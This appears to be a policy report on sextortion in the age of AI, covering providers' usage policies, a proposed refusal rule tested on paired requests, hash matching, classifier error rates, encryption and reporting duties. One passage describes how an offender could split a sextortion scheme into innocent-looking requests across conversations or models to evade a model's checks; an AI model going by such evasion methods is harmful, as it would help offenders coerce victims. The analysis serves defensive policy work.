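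The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve fake pictures. Cybertip.ca warned in October 2026 about fakes made from profile photos, and the family of Elijah Heacock found an AI-generated nude on his phone. This may be partly because victims can often tell that a picture is fake but not whether a person or a program worded the threat. Some offenders therefore probably already use models for translation and to invent identities. People also fear sextortion run entirely by AI, but this report documents no case of it.

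### What the companies' rules cover

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes rules for users from policies on how a model behaves. For example, a company may train its model to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mostly covers model behaviour, largely through direct instructions to the model. Rules for users are easier to compare, but they mainly determine when a company may close an account and don't show what its model will refuse.

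OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, mention sextortion only where the target is under 18. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, does the same, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by a site that tracks company terms. Both companies rely on broader bans to cover adults. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) mentions neither sextortion nor extortion. The rules of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, don't mention sextortion, extortion, threats or harassment.

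Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* names sextortion and covers coercing people for money, favours or intimate images by threatening to expose their intimate images or "intimate information". But Meta wrote it for content on its social platforms, and people who use Meta's AI products must also follow separate Meta AI Terms (ConductAtlas, 2026), so it isn't clear how far the platform rule governs requests to Meta's assistant. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, for an older model that anyone can download, bans threatening people, defrauding them and exploiting children, but doesn't name sextortion.

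Google's rules for its messaging service, Google Chat, are more specific and name sextortion of both children and adults (Google, 2025). They were last updated in September 2025.

| Rules | Names sextortion | Adults | False images | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For under-18s only | Bans on threats, intimidation and non-consensual intimate content | Named for sexual images of children; a ban on deceptive likenesses helps adults | Not mentioned |
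| Anthropic | For under-18s only | Bans on extortion, intimidation and threats to share intimate images | Named | Not mentioned |
| Google, generative AI | No | Bans on intimidation, scams and non-consensual intimate images | Covered, since the rules concern generated content | Not mentioned |
| Google, Chat | Yes | Named | Not mentioned | Named for children |
| Meta, social platforms | Yes | Named | Named in the rule on sharing images | Not mentioned |
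| SpaceXSI | No | Bans on scams and on illegal or abusive conduct | Ban on undressing real people | Not mentioned |

A usage policy that doesn't mention sextortion still doesn't permit it, because blackmail is a crime and every one of these companies bans illegal use of its AI in some form. But a general ban leaves unclear cases to the judgment of whoever applies it, and a threat about a picture that doesn't exist is one of those cases. A policy that names sextortion only when the victim is a minor doesn't help a model much either, because the model seldom knows how old the recipient is.

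Google's Chat rules already have good wording for the bluff. They forbid blackmailing a child by using "real or alleged access" to the child's intimate images. The rules describe this ban as applying to Google's products generally, so it probably covers the company's chatbot too, though a user would have to read the rules for a different service to find it. The matching rule for adults is about threats to spread "their" intimate content, so someone could argue that it doesn't cover a bluffer who has none. Adding "real or alleged" to the rules for AI products, for people of any age, would make clear that they cover bluffs.

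That wording still wouldn't cover a threat to create an image. Anthropic bans threats to share intimate images, including AI-made ones. That ban doesn't cover a threat only to make an image, though Anthropic's ban on intimidating people probably does. Meta bans offers to make such images with AI services, but that rule seems aimed at people who advertise undressing apps.

The rules on false identity also differ. Google bans impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" in order to deceive. The girl in a sextortion case is often invented, so Google would have to rely on its ban on scams and other deception. SpaceXSI bans deceptively impersonating a real person, and its bans on falsifying identities and creating fake accounts should cover an invented girl. Anthropic bans creating fake personas to convince people they are dealing with a human, and separately bans content designed to impersonate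 a minor. The second ban fits offenders who target 15-year-old boys by claiming to be the same age.

### A rule based on function

A provider could cover all these cases by having its model refuse to write text that, if sent, would use fear of sexual exposure to pressure a real person into complying. This rule would apply even if the text contains nothing sexual and no image exists.

Conversational models should judge a text by what it would do to the recipient. A filter for sexual words could block a frank leaflet about sexual health and miss a polite sentence that terrifies someone who knows which picture it refers to. A rule that depended on a real image would fail because neither the model nor the recipient can check whether the image exists. A sextortion threat has something to hold over the recipient, a demand, and a condition linking them, and a model can look for these even when the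 wording only implies them.

The rule also has to cover existing text. Otherwise an offender could bring his own draft and have the model sharpen it or translate it into the target's language.

The wording doesn't cover two kinds of request. The first is for help planning a threat. An offender might ask which of a woman's relatives he should mention, or how long a deadline to set. He wouldn't send her the answer, but it would help him threaten her, so the model should refuse once the conversation shows that there is a threat. The second is for a threat with no demand. Zara's friend asked her for nothing, so a message like his wouldn't make anyone comply. The model should still refuse to write it because it is intimidation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban.

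A model that can send messages should make the same check before sending each one. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems, which is reasonable for an honest business but does not protect the victim when the user is the offender.

### The rule tried on paired requests

An offender and a victim can both paste in the same conversation and ask for the next message. The model doesn't have to work out who is asking if it considers what it would be writing. A message refusing to pay contains no threat, and an offender who got one by posing as a victim would gain almost nothing, though often the best advice is not to reply at all. The blackmailer's next message would contain a threat whoever asked for it, including someone who says he only wants to know what to expect. The model can tell him what offenders tend to do next without writing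 the message.

The rule is too strict for one kind of victim. A woman may want to warn a colleague that if he sends her another unwanted sexual picture, she will show their employer the first one. Read literally, the rule stops the model from helping her, because she is threatening sexual exposure to make him comply, even though she is only demanding that he leave her alone. The model can help her tell him to stop and say that she will report him, which is nearly as forceful. It should still refuse to help her threaten to post the picture online.

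If a novelist asks for a chapter in which a boy is blackmailed, the model should write it, including the boy's panic, the sender's coldness and the gist of the messages. It can quote a line or two of the messages in the scene. An offender could copy a line, but he would get little that he couldn't find elsewhere. The model should refuse if the user drops the story and asks for the messages alone, in several versions, or gives the boy the name and school of someone who seems to be real.

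A model can help a teacher prepare a lesson by explaining how sextortion attempts usually develop and which signs pupils should notice. But if the teacher then asks for a realistic threat to send to the class as a test, like the fake phishing e-mails companies send their staff, the model should refuse. The purpose is good, but a pupil who opened the message wouldn't know it was a test and might spend the night terrified.

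A moderator may need to know whether a message is coercive, or what an odd phrase or a threat in another language means. The model should help with all of this, because the threat already exists and the moderator is reading it. Translating a threat into the moderator's language is harmless, but the direction of translation matters more than the content, because translating it into the recipient's language could help the offender deliver it.

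Moderators sometimes need hundreds of invented threats to train a classifier, and an offender could make the same request. A provider can handle moderators' requests outside its ordinary service. OpenAI may grant some partners exceptions to some of its rules after reviewing their safeguards, and Anthropic runs programmes that give adjusted access to verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither company lists content moderation among its examples, but the same approach would work for it.

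A model can help a creditor write a firm letter stating the sum, the date, the late fee and the court he will go to. If he wants to mention pictures he found on the debtor's phone, the model should refuse, even if the debt is real. Indian loan-app collectors used this method on people who did owe money. Anthropic explicitly bans abusive debt collection. Threatening to tell the debtor's wife about an affair involves no image, so it isn't sextortion in the strict sense, but it is a threat to expose a sexual secret and the rule covers it. Meta's phrase "intimate information" probably covers it too.

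**A former partner hinting at old photos.** This is the hardest of the six cases. A man wants help writing a warm message to the woman who left him, and he wants to mention the photos they took together. The same sentence could be a harmless reference to a beach holiday or, if the photos are intimate and she knows it, a threat meant to frighten her into meeting him.

The answer depends on whether the photos are intimate, whether he wants something from her, whether she has told him to stop writing, and what he said about her earlier in the conversation. The model can ask, and it can offer to write the message without mentioning the photos, since a sincere man would lose very little by leaving them out. If he insists on keeping them in and won't explain why, the model has good reason to stop. A former partner who appears in the photos and wants them deleted has to mention them, and the model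 should help write that message.

Several of these users may be lying about who they are, but the rule still works fairly well because the model never has to believe them. Someone posing as a teacher gets a list of warning signs like the one NCMEC publishes, and someone posing as a moderator gets an explanation of a threat he wrote. The main questions are whether a real person would receive the text and whether it would make that person's sexual privacy depend on meeting a demand. It matters much less whether the debt is genuine or the picture exists.

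### Fiction, hidden intent and split requests

Blackmail is an old subject for novels, plays and films, and a cautious model could easily refuse it altogether. That would be a loss, partly because stories are one way for teenagers to learn how the crime works. The rule allows the subject and limits only text that someone could send as it stands. It most restricts novels told entirely in text messages, because every threat in them is ready to send. The model can still write such a book if the characters are invented and the threats are part of a longer exchange that advances the story. Providers' own rules also leave room for fiction. Google may make exceptions for artistic or educational reasons, and Anthropic's ban on fake personas doesn't prohibit clearly disclosed fiction. Some writers will still be refused unfairly.

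When a threat is explicit, the user's hidden intent matters less for text than for images, because the message is coercive whatever the user had in mind. Intent matters a great deal when the threat is only hinted at, as with the old photos, and a model that sees only one message will misjudge some of those cases.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a partial remedy, though for threats of violence. Human reviewers look at flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, because automated systems can miss intent. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, also describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions. Waiting for repeated violations is too lenient when someone has asked for a finished threat to a named person, though it makes sense for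 a clumsy joke, because a single threatening message is enough to do the harm.

Splitting the request into parts is a more serious problem. An offender can ask for a dating profile, some flirtatious replies, a translation, and then a stern payment reminder with a blank where the consequence should go. Each request looks ordinary, and the rule wouldn't stop any of them alone. A model can catch some of this by reading the whole conversation before it writes the last piece. It could also ask what belongs in the blank. But an offender can get around both checks by opening a new conversation for each piece or using a different company's model for each.

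Refusing every request that might be part of a sextortion scheme would mean refusing dating profiles and translations, which millions of people want for good reasons. It is better to accept that the rule will miss schemes split across several requests and to leave those to account checks, which can cover more than one conversation. Even when the rule misses such a scheme, the offender still has to write the threat himself or find one.

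### The objection that scripts are free

Sextortion scripts are easy to find because they circulate openly, according to the Associated Press (AP) story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. If a student in Lagos can get a tested script from his roommate, a chatbot's refusal to write a new one won't protect the boy he is about to contact.

This argument is mostly right about the opening demand, and a provider shouldn't claim to prevent sextortion by refusing to write it. The argument is less convincing about everything after that. A script can't answer a victim who says that his father is a policeman, and it doesn't help much with a language it wasn't written in or with fifty victims who reply at once. A model could add most in these cases, and the rule covers them whenever the reply keeps up the threat.

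Scripts also suit some offenders better than others, because they are written for people who want money from strangers. A man who wants his former wife to drop a custody claim needs a message about her, and he may have no friends who share scripts. The same AP account describes scamming as often a temporary way to make ends meet, for instance while finishing university. That suggests a steady supply of beginners, who have the most to gain from a model's help. But these beginners also have friends with scripts, so refusing the former husband probably matters more than refusing the student.

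Whether refusal is worth a small gain depends on how much it hinders legitimate users. Suppose 2,000 people ask a model for a blackmail message with no story around it, and 1,900 of them are writers or merely curious. Suppose also that only one of the other 100 gives up because the model refuses. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either proportion. In this example, refusal inconveniences 1,900 people and spares one person from blackmail. That is worthwhile if the 1,900 can get a scene or an explanation instead, but not if the model won't discuss blackmail at all, because it then also turns away teachers, moderators and quite possibly victims.

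The free availability of scripts is a good argument against a broad rule but a weak one against a narrow rule. A provider can also be permissive with fiction, because a few lines of dialogue in a chapter add almost nothing to the scripts offenders already share.

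## Detecting coercion when there is no image to match

A platform can find copies of a known intimate image by comparing files. To find a threat sent without an image, it has to interpret messages and behaviour, which is harder and produces far more false alarms.

### How hash matching works

Two free services let people who fear a release start the comparison themselves. Adults can use StopNCII.org, which Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL. People who were under 18 in the image can use NCMEC's Take It Down. According to *How StopNCII.org Works* and NCMEC's *Take It Down*, the two follow nearly the same steps:

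1. The person selects the image on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device computes a hash. The image itself stays where it is.
3. The service stores the hash and passes it to participating companies.
4. Each company looks for matching images on its services.
5. If a company finds a match, it can remove the image or limit its spread.

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash also finds pictures that look very similar. A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average. An 8-by-8 grid gives a string of 64 ones and zeros, and a copy saved at lower quality gives nearly the same string. StopNCII uses two perceptual methods, PDQ and PhotoDNA, for photos, according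 to its *FAQ*.

Nobody at either service sees the picture, so they can't confirm that it is intimate. StopNCII therefore leaves platforms to look at a matching image and decide whether it breaks their rules. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* tells companies to use documented evidence of how well the technology performs to decide how many matches people should check.

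StopNCII was protecting 2 million images by late 2025, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Its 17 partners included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snap, Reddit and X. Take It Down received more than 166,000 hashes in 2024, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. In May, Ofcom (2026) added hash matching for intimate images, including explicit deepfakes, to the measures it recommends to certain sites and apps in the UK.

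### Where matching stops

Whether any of this helps depends on the offender's lever.

| Lever | What the victim can hash | What matching can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | The victim's own copy, if there is one | Find copies on participating services |
| Synthetic intimate image | The fake, if the victim has a copy | Find copies of that fake, but not of a different one |
| Claimed image | Nothing | Nothing |
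| Threat to create | Nothing | Nothing until a fake exists and the victim has a copy |

A new fake has no earlier copy in any database. Having another fake of the same woman in the database doesn't help either, because perceptual hashing compares how images look, and Ofcom notes that very different images of the same thing don't match.

The victim may also have no copy of a real image, for example when the offender secretly recorded a video call. StopNCII lets victims of webcam blackmail hash screenshots, but warns that this may not stop someone sharing the video. NCMEC tells young people not to download an image in order to submit it, and refers those who don't have it on their device to the CyberTipline. If the offender passes off someone else's nude as the victim's, the victim can't submit it to StopNCII, which accepts only pictures of the person submitting them.

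Even when image matching works, it catches an image only when someone tries to share it. Most strangers who make these threats never seem to carry them out, so there is usually no upload to catch, only messages. Hashing the image may still calm a victim who has a copy, since it gives them something useful to do, but the platform can't learn from a hash that someone is threatening them.

### What a threat leaves behind

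The most direct sign of coercion is a demand tied to a threat of exposure, which a classifier can look for whether or not the sender has a picture. Thorn found that offenders often tell victims repeatedly that exposure will ruin their lives, which gives a classifier more evidence than a single demand.

Another sign is a rapid turn from friendliness to threat. Strangers who practise sextortion often make their first threat within a day of making contact, while people who are simply flirting rarely demand money that soon. A program can detect this change only if it follows the conversation instead of scoring each message separately.

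Platforms can detect an offender who threatens many people by looking for patterns across accounts, such as the same wording in many conversations, new accounts that contact one teenager after another, and payment details that keep reappearing. The sextortion spam of 2018 and 2019 shows how much a platform can learn without any image. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues sorted the e-mails into 96 templates, but they had to read the templates to find those that made the same threat in different words and merge them into 35 campaigns. A language model could now do much of that reading. Payment addresses can also link e-mails that share no wording.

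These patterns mostly expose strangers who target many people. A former partner threatens one person from an account she already knows, perhaps after months of ordinary conversation. A classifier may then have only the wording to analyze, and that may be just a hint about old photos.

### Who sees which signal

| Signal | Platform that can read messages | End-to-end encrypted platform | AI provider |
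|---|---|---|---|
| Demand tied to exposure | In the message | Only if a user reports it | When someone asks a model to write, translate or explain the threat |
| Rapid turn to a threat | If the whole conversation stays on the platform | Not the words, though usually the timing and contacts | Only if the offender runs the conversation through a model |
| Patterns across accounts | Repeated text, and accounts that contact many strangers | Account activity without the text | Similar requests, but usually not who receives the result |
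| Making of a fake | Only when someone uploads it | No | The photo and the instruction |

AI shifts some of the evidence of sextortion from the messaging platform to the AI provider. Wyss and colleagues point out that an offender who fakes an image deals with an AI service instead of coaxing a picture out of the victim. The platform then sees little before the threat arrives, but the provider of a hosted model could see the attempt to make the fake.

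Offenders also split the evidence by changing apps. Thorn found that they move victims to encrypted messaging services, so the first company may see only the flirting and the second can't read the threats that follow.

A hosted chatbot's provider can normally read what users type, even if they later send the message through an encrypted app. That helps only if the offender uses a hosted model, and he may already have a script or run a model on his own computer.

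### What published classifiers achieve

*The Imitation Game* (2025), a paper on using language models against crimes committed through chat, argues that keyword matching, fixed rules and user reports are poorly suited to sextortion and romance scams because the offender builds trust before exploiting it. The early messages contain nothing that a keyword filter would catch.

Published error rates for detecting sextortion in text are hard to find. The closest research concerns grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child for sexual purposes. Most grooming classifiers label whole chats as "grooming" or "not grooming", according to *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025). Classifying a chat after it ends is too late to prevent much harm, so the study estimates degrees of risk instead.

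A follow-up, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), tested models that turn sentences into numbers representing their meaning. Earlier work had found that models scored some of the most dangerous exchanges much too low because offenders wrote in hints and coded language. The follow-up found that the amount of coded language depended on who was on the other end of the chat, and that the models' performance varied with that amount.

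Researchers mostly train grooming classifiers on stings, in which adults pose as children. Real victims' chats are harder to obtain and their language differs, so a classifier that does well on stings may do worse for real victims. Sextortion for money is probably easier to recognise than grooming, because the offender has to state his demand plainly enough for a frightened teenager to obey it. A former partner's hints, however, are closer to the coded language that defeated these classifiers.

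*Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022) gives fuller figures, though the models it tested are now old. In the category it calls communication and coordination, the best of 13 models labelled 78% of the items correctly. That model found 87% of the items that belonged to the category, and 84% of the items it put there belonged.

Those results are weaker than they look, because the numbers imply that about 73% of all the items belonged to the category. A program that answered "yes" every time would have been right 73% of the time. The numbers also imply that the best model wrongly labelled about 45% of the items that didn't belong. We can't infer from this how often it would flag ordinary people, because the study concerned conversations about child exploitation, in which even the items outside the category may look suspicious. But a classifier with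 error rates anywhere near these would be useless on a messaging platform, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

### Why most flags would be wrong

*Short Text Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Exploitation Material* (2020), a study of file names, uses two measures that also apply here. *Recall* is the share of harmful items a classifier catches, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. Overall accuracy is misleading when harmful items are rare, because a classifier that never flags anything will be right almost every time.

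The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is coercive, and that a classifier catches 90% of the coercive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Its precision is

(0.00001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

So fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Now add an independent second check that keeps 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. For 10 million conversations, the results are:

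| Stage (invented numbers) | Coercive | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

The second check raises the number of true cases the system misses from 10 to 19 in every 100, but it cuts the conversations moderators have to read from about 10,000 to about 180.

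The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both react to the same words, the second might keep half of the false flags instead of 1%. It would then pass on about 5,000 harmless conversations along with the 81 coercive ones, and only 1.6% of the flags would be correct.

A company can also run the classifier only on conversations where coercion is more common. Suppose account patterns identify a group of conversations in which 1 in 1,000 is coercive. Without a second check, about 47% of the original classifier's flags in that group would be correct. But this approach would miss every case outside the group, probably including most threats from partners and former partners.

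### Who the false alarms are

Many false alarms would involve people who have a good reason to quote a threat, although the example treats false alarms as random. A victim pastes the offender's messages into a chatbot to ask whether the threat is serious, or sends them to a friend. A counsellor repeats a client's account to a colleague. A novelist asks for help with a chapter about blackmail, and a moderator asks what a threat in another language means.

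A second check that only rereads the words will still flag most conversations in which a victim pastes a threat, because the words really are a threat. Both checks then fail on the people a company should least want to flag. To do better, the second check has to work out who wrote the threat and whether the user wants to send it, answer it or understand it. The surrounding conversation often makes this clear. Someone who pastes a threat and asks a chatbot "what should I do?" is probably not planning to send it.

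Even when a messaging platform correctly flags a conversation, it could penalise both the victim and the offender if it doesn't identify who sent the threat. A boy who lost his account this way might also lose the messages that prove what happened. How much harm such errors do depends on what the company does after a flag, which could be anything from showing a warning to filing a report.

### What companies say they deploy

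Companies have made more specific statements about hash matching than about threats. Meta told SWGfL in 2025 that it would soon use StopNCII to give other companies hashes of intimate images it had removed from its apps. Reddit said working with StopNCII had significantly strengthened its detection and enforcement.

Meta told the Associated Press that it had delayed default encryption of private messages until it had built safety features that work in encrypted environments, the Daily Sitka Sentinel reports. PayPal, which sees payments but not messages, said it invests extensively in systems to disrupt suspicious activity. It had also deleted three accounts identified by AP that sextortionists in Nigeria had used to move money.

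None of these statements includes an error rate. A company could publish its precision and recall for sextortion detection without revealing which signals it uses, and outsiders could then judge whether its system does better than the hypothetical one above.

### The dispute over encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption hides the text of a threat, as well as any image, from the platform. Child-safety groups object because US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, and they can't become aware of messages they can't read. NCMEC told AP that the spread of encryption had made abuse harder to detect and had contributed to a 19% drop in reports in 2024. Meta, which files more reports than any other company, finished making encryption the default on Facebook Messenger that year.

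The 19% fall covers reports of all kinds and seems to be the same drop of about 7 million that NCMEC described to Congress. Much of it may have happened because companies could no longer match known abuse images. Reports of financial sextortion, by contrast, rose sharply the following year. They might have risen faster without encryption, but a fall in total reports can't show that.

AP also obtained figures from Cybertip.ca showing that reports of financial sextortion on TikTok rose steeply after the platform began letting users exchange images in direct messages in 2025. FRONTLINE presents such data as evidence that privacy measures have made teenagers more vulnerable. But TikTok's messages aren't end-to-end encrypted, which TikTok argues makes the platform less attractive to offenders, so the figures are better evidence about private image sharing than about encryption. In a January 2026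 alert listed on its *Online Harms* page, Cybertip.ca likewise described private messaging as a key facilitator of online sexual violence against teenagers, whether or not the messages are encrypted. The TikTok figures also count against the view that the answer is to let platforms read messages, since reports rose even though TikTok could read them.

Encryption also protects people from sextortion. Someone who breaks into a company's servers can't get intimate pictures that the company itself can't open, so offenders have fewer real images to use. Encryption also protects a woman asking a friend for help against a violent partner. Scanning everyone's messages would mean examining millions of harmless conversations to find a few coercive ones, and the invented example shows how many innocent people even a good classifier would flag.

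A check that runs on the recipient's phone avoids part of this conflict. It could warn a teenager that a message looks like sextortion without sending anything to the company, and the only harm from a false alarm would be an unnecessary warning. It would not stop the offender from moving on to the next target unless the recipient also reported him.

Recipients can still report encrypted messages, because they can read them and pass them on. Yet 9to5Mac reports that Australia's online safety regulator found gaps on services including WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord and Google Messages, and that some had no clear way to report sexual extortion. WhatsApp was second only to Instagram in sextortion complaints to the regulator, according to Agarwal (2026) in *Instagram and WhatsApp lead in sextortion reports, iMessage is weaponized against teenagers*. When a bluff arrives through an encrypted app,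 the victim's report may be the company's only way to learn what the offender wrote. Companies could add a clear reporting option without weakening encryption, though it would still miss the many victims who are too ashamed to tell anyone.

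## Reporting threats and answering the people threatened

A provider that suspects someone is using its model for sextortion can respond in four ways. Mistakes do more harm with some responses than with others, so each response calls for a different degree of certainty.

| Response | What the provider does | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model declines to write the text or make the image | A novelist has to rephrase a request |
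| Warn or close | The provider warns the user, or suspends or closes the account | An innocent user loses access, or a victim loses messages that prove the crime |
| Report | The provider sends details to a tip line or the police | Strangers read private messages, and investigators lose time |
| Help | The model advises the person under threat | Someone who isn't in danger reads advice they don't need |

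A refusal may be enough for a man who asks for one ambiguous message about old photos, but a user who asks for a finished threat to a named 14-year-old should also be reported and have their account closed. A model can help anyone who describes a threat, so it needs hardly any evidence before doing so.

Providers sometimes close accounts by mistake. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and upheld about 42,000 of them. Presumably few of the bans involved sextortion, and nobody knows how many of the users who didn't appeal had done nothing wrong.

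### What US companies must report

US law requires online companies to report certain crimes against children to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence. It doesn't have to monitor users or search for offences, and it decides what details to include.

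Until 2024 the duty covered only child sexual abuse material. That year the REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and the coercion or enticement of a minor into illegal sexual activity. It also required companies to keep the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. The maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users and to $600,000 for smaller ones, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes.

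The wording leaves some doubt about messages that contain no image:

| Message to someone under 18 | Must a US company report it? |
|---|---|
| Demands sexual acts or images | Yes, because the law covers attempts to coerce a child and doesn't require an image |
| Demands money and claims to have a sexual image | Probably, because the sender is claiming to possess illegal material |
| Demands money and threatens to create an image | Perhaps not, but the company may report a planned offence |

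The doubt arises because the enticement offence concerns sexual activity, so a demand for money alone doesn't fit it. But NCMEC's *Guidelines on Identifiers of Online Enticement and Child Sex Trafficking* (2024) treat sextortion for money as enticement. They list offenders' tactics, including false claims to hold images and the use of synthetic images made from innocent photos. The guidelines create no legal duties of their own. A company that wants to be safe should still report all three kinds of message, since it can't tell whether the sender has an image.

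Companies have no such duty when the victim is an adult, because every offence on the list concerns minors. A threat often contains no mention of the recipient's age, so a company may not know whether the law applies.

The duty might also apply when a victim confides in a company's chatbot, because the text doesn't limit it to crimes committed on the company's own service. If an employee reads a 15-year-old's account of a stranger demanding nudes, the company arguably has to report it. The company could argue that it doesn't "know" about an account that only its model has read.

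AI companies mainly report images. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 97% concerned abuse material that its systems had recognised. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. This may be because few offenders use its models to threaten children, or because its systems detect images much more easily than threats.

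### When AI companies go to the police

For adults, the decision rests with each company's own policy.

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It wrote this rule with violence in mind, and a case in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, has shaped it. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user there without telling the police. About eight months later that user allegedly killed eight people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

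O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning in the user's account. The company had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account today. It also discovered that the user had opened a second account. Closing an account takes one tool away from an offender but doesn't protect the person he is threatening.

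OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It gave no breakdown, so the number involving sextortion is unknown.

ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities* quotes Anthropic's promise to report the coercion or enticement of a minor into sexual activity. Anthropic has given itself wide discretion in other cases. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* reports that since July 2026 the company may share consumers' conversations with the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order. That policy doesn't cover business accounts. Meta's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, allow the company to share information where reasonably necessary to deal with fraud and other illegal activity.

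| Company | When it goes to the police | Would this cover a threat to an adult? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Clearly only if the case involves physical danger |
| Anthropic | Promises to report coercion of minors; may share other conversations in good faith | Allowed, not promised |
| Meta | May share information to deal with illegal activity | Allowed, not promised |

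OpenAI's rule fits sextortion awkwardly because the offender usually doesn't threaten physical violence. Its reviewers no longer insist on a stated target, method and time, though sextortion threats usually include all three. The offender names the victim, says what he will send and sets a deadline. The main physical danger is that the victim will attempt suicide. If the offender is the user, a suicide attempt could count as harm to someone else, and OpenAI could reasonably say so in its rules.

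Companies follow a separate procedure when the police request user data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) requires valid legal process, or a good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury. A detective investigating the blackmail of an adult will therefore usually need a court order or similar document.

### Reporting early and reporting wrongly

The main argument for reporting early is that financial sextortion can run its course within hours. Coffren told the Senate that most of the children who died had no known mental health condition or earlier suicidal thoughts, so parents and teachers may have no reason to watch a child who is at risk. A company that waits until it is certain may report too late. Coffren also credits the REPORT Act with bringing help to more children, though her testimony doesn't measure how many would otherwise have gone without help.

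Early reports help only if someone can act on them. In 2024, NCMEC's systems alerted its staff to more than 1,400 reports a day with signs of imminent danger. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about 145 a day. If the number of alerts stayed similar, staff had to pick out roughly one in ten to escalate.

AI companies have added to the work of handling reports. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected abuse material in training data, with nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. NCMEC also named companies, including xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, whose reports mostly lacked enough detail to show where the offence took place. Amazon and xAI had improved their reporting by early 2026.

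Police have limited capacity too. In June the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, or TBI (2026), had four agents trying to identify and find more than 150 child victims of sextortion. Automatically reporting every novelist and worried parent who quotes a threat would make their search harder. Many flags are likely to be wrong, so a person should check each one before a company reports it.

A correct report can also hurt the victim. It may reveal to a boy's parents that he is gay, or to a violent partner that a woman has sought help. People who expect a chatbot to pass on what they type may also stop confiding in it, though none of the studies of chatbots' answers measured this.

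*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent panel of experts for borderline ones. A panel could help with a former partner's hints, which may unfold over weeks, but it would probably be too slow for a teenager facing a deadline that evening.

If the user is threatening a child, the company should report him even when it doubts that an image exists. If the user is an adult victim, she should normally decide for herself whether to report, and the model can help her do it. If the user is a child victim, the law may require the company to report, but the company can tell the child what it will do and why. An immediate danger to life should outweigh either victim's wish for privacy.

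### The standard advice

Tip lines and police in different countries give much the same advice:

1. Don't pay, and don't send more images. Cooperating rarely stops the blackmail, according to NCMEC, which tells children to get help before they decide anything.
2. Keep the evidence. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) advises parents to save messages, usernames and other details, but not to pass on any harmful image.
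3. Stop replying.
4. Tell someone you trust.
5. Report it to the platform, and to a tip line or the police.

Victims should save the evidence before they block the offender, because blocking or deleting an account can make the messages disappear. Stopping contact needs more care when the offender is a partner or former partner, who may know where the victim lives. The victim may want to talk to a domestic violence service first.

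Children in the United States can report threats to the CyberTipline, and children in Canada can use Cybertip.ca. Adults can go to the police. In the United States, the FBI also has an online form for people whose intimate images were stolen, where they can describe when and how the offender got the images, where the images appeared and what threats followed. Someone who has received only a threat can use the FBI's general internet crime site, and anyone in immediate danger should call 911.

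Children often report sextortion themselves. Among public reports where NCMEC knew the reporter's relationship to the child, 94% came from the child or a parent, and most of those came from the child.

### Real image, fake or bluff

Cybertip.ca's *AI deepfakes increasingly used in sextortion tactics* gives the same core advice for fakes as tip lines give for real pictures: don't give in, seek help, and remember that it isn't your fault. The advice applies to both because it doesn't depend on what the offender has. Payment can't prove that he deleted a real image or stop him from making another fake. If he is bluffing, payment shows him that the bluff worked. Whether the image is real, fake or nonexistent, the messages are evidence, and a friend or parent can help.

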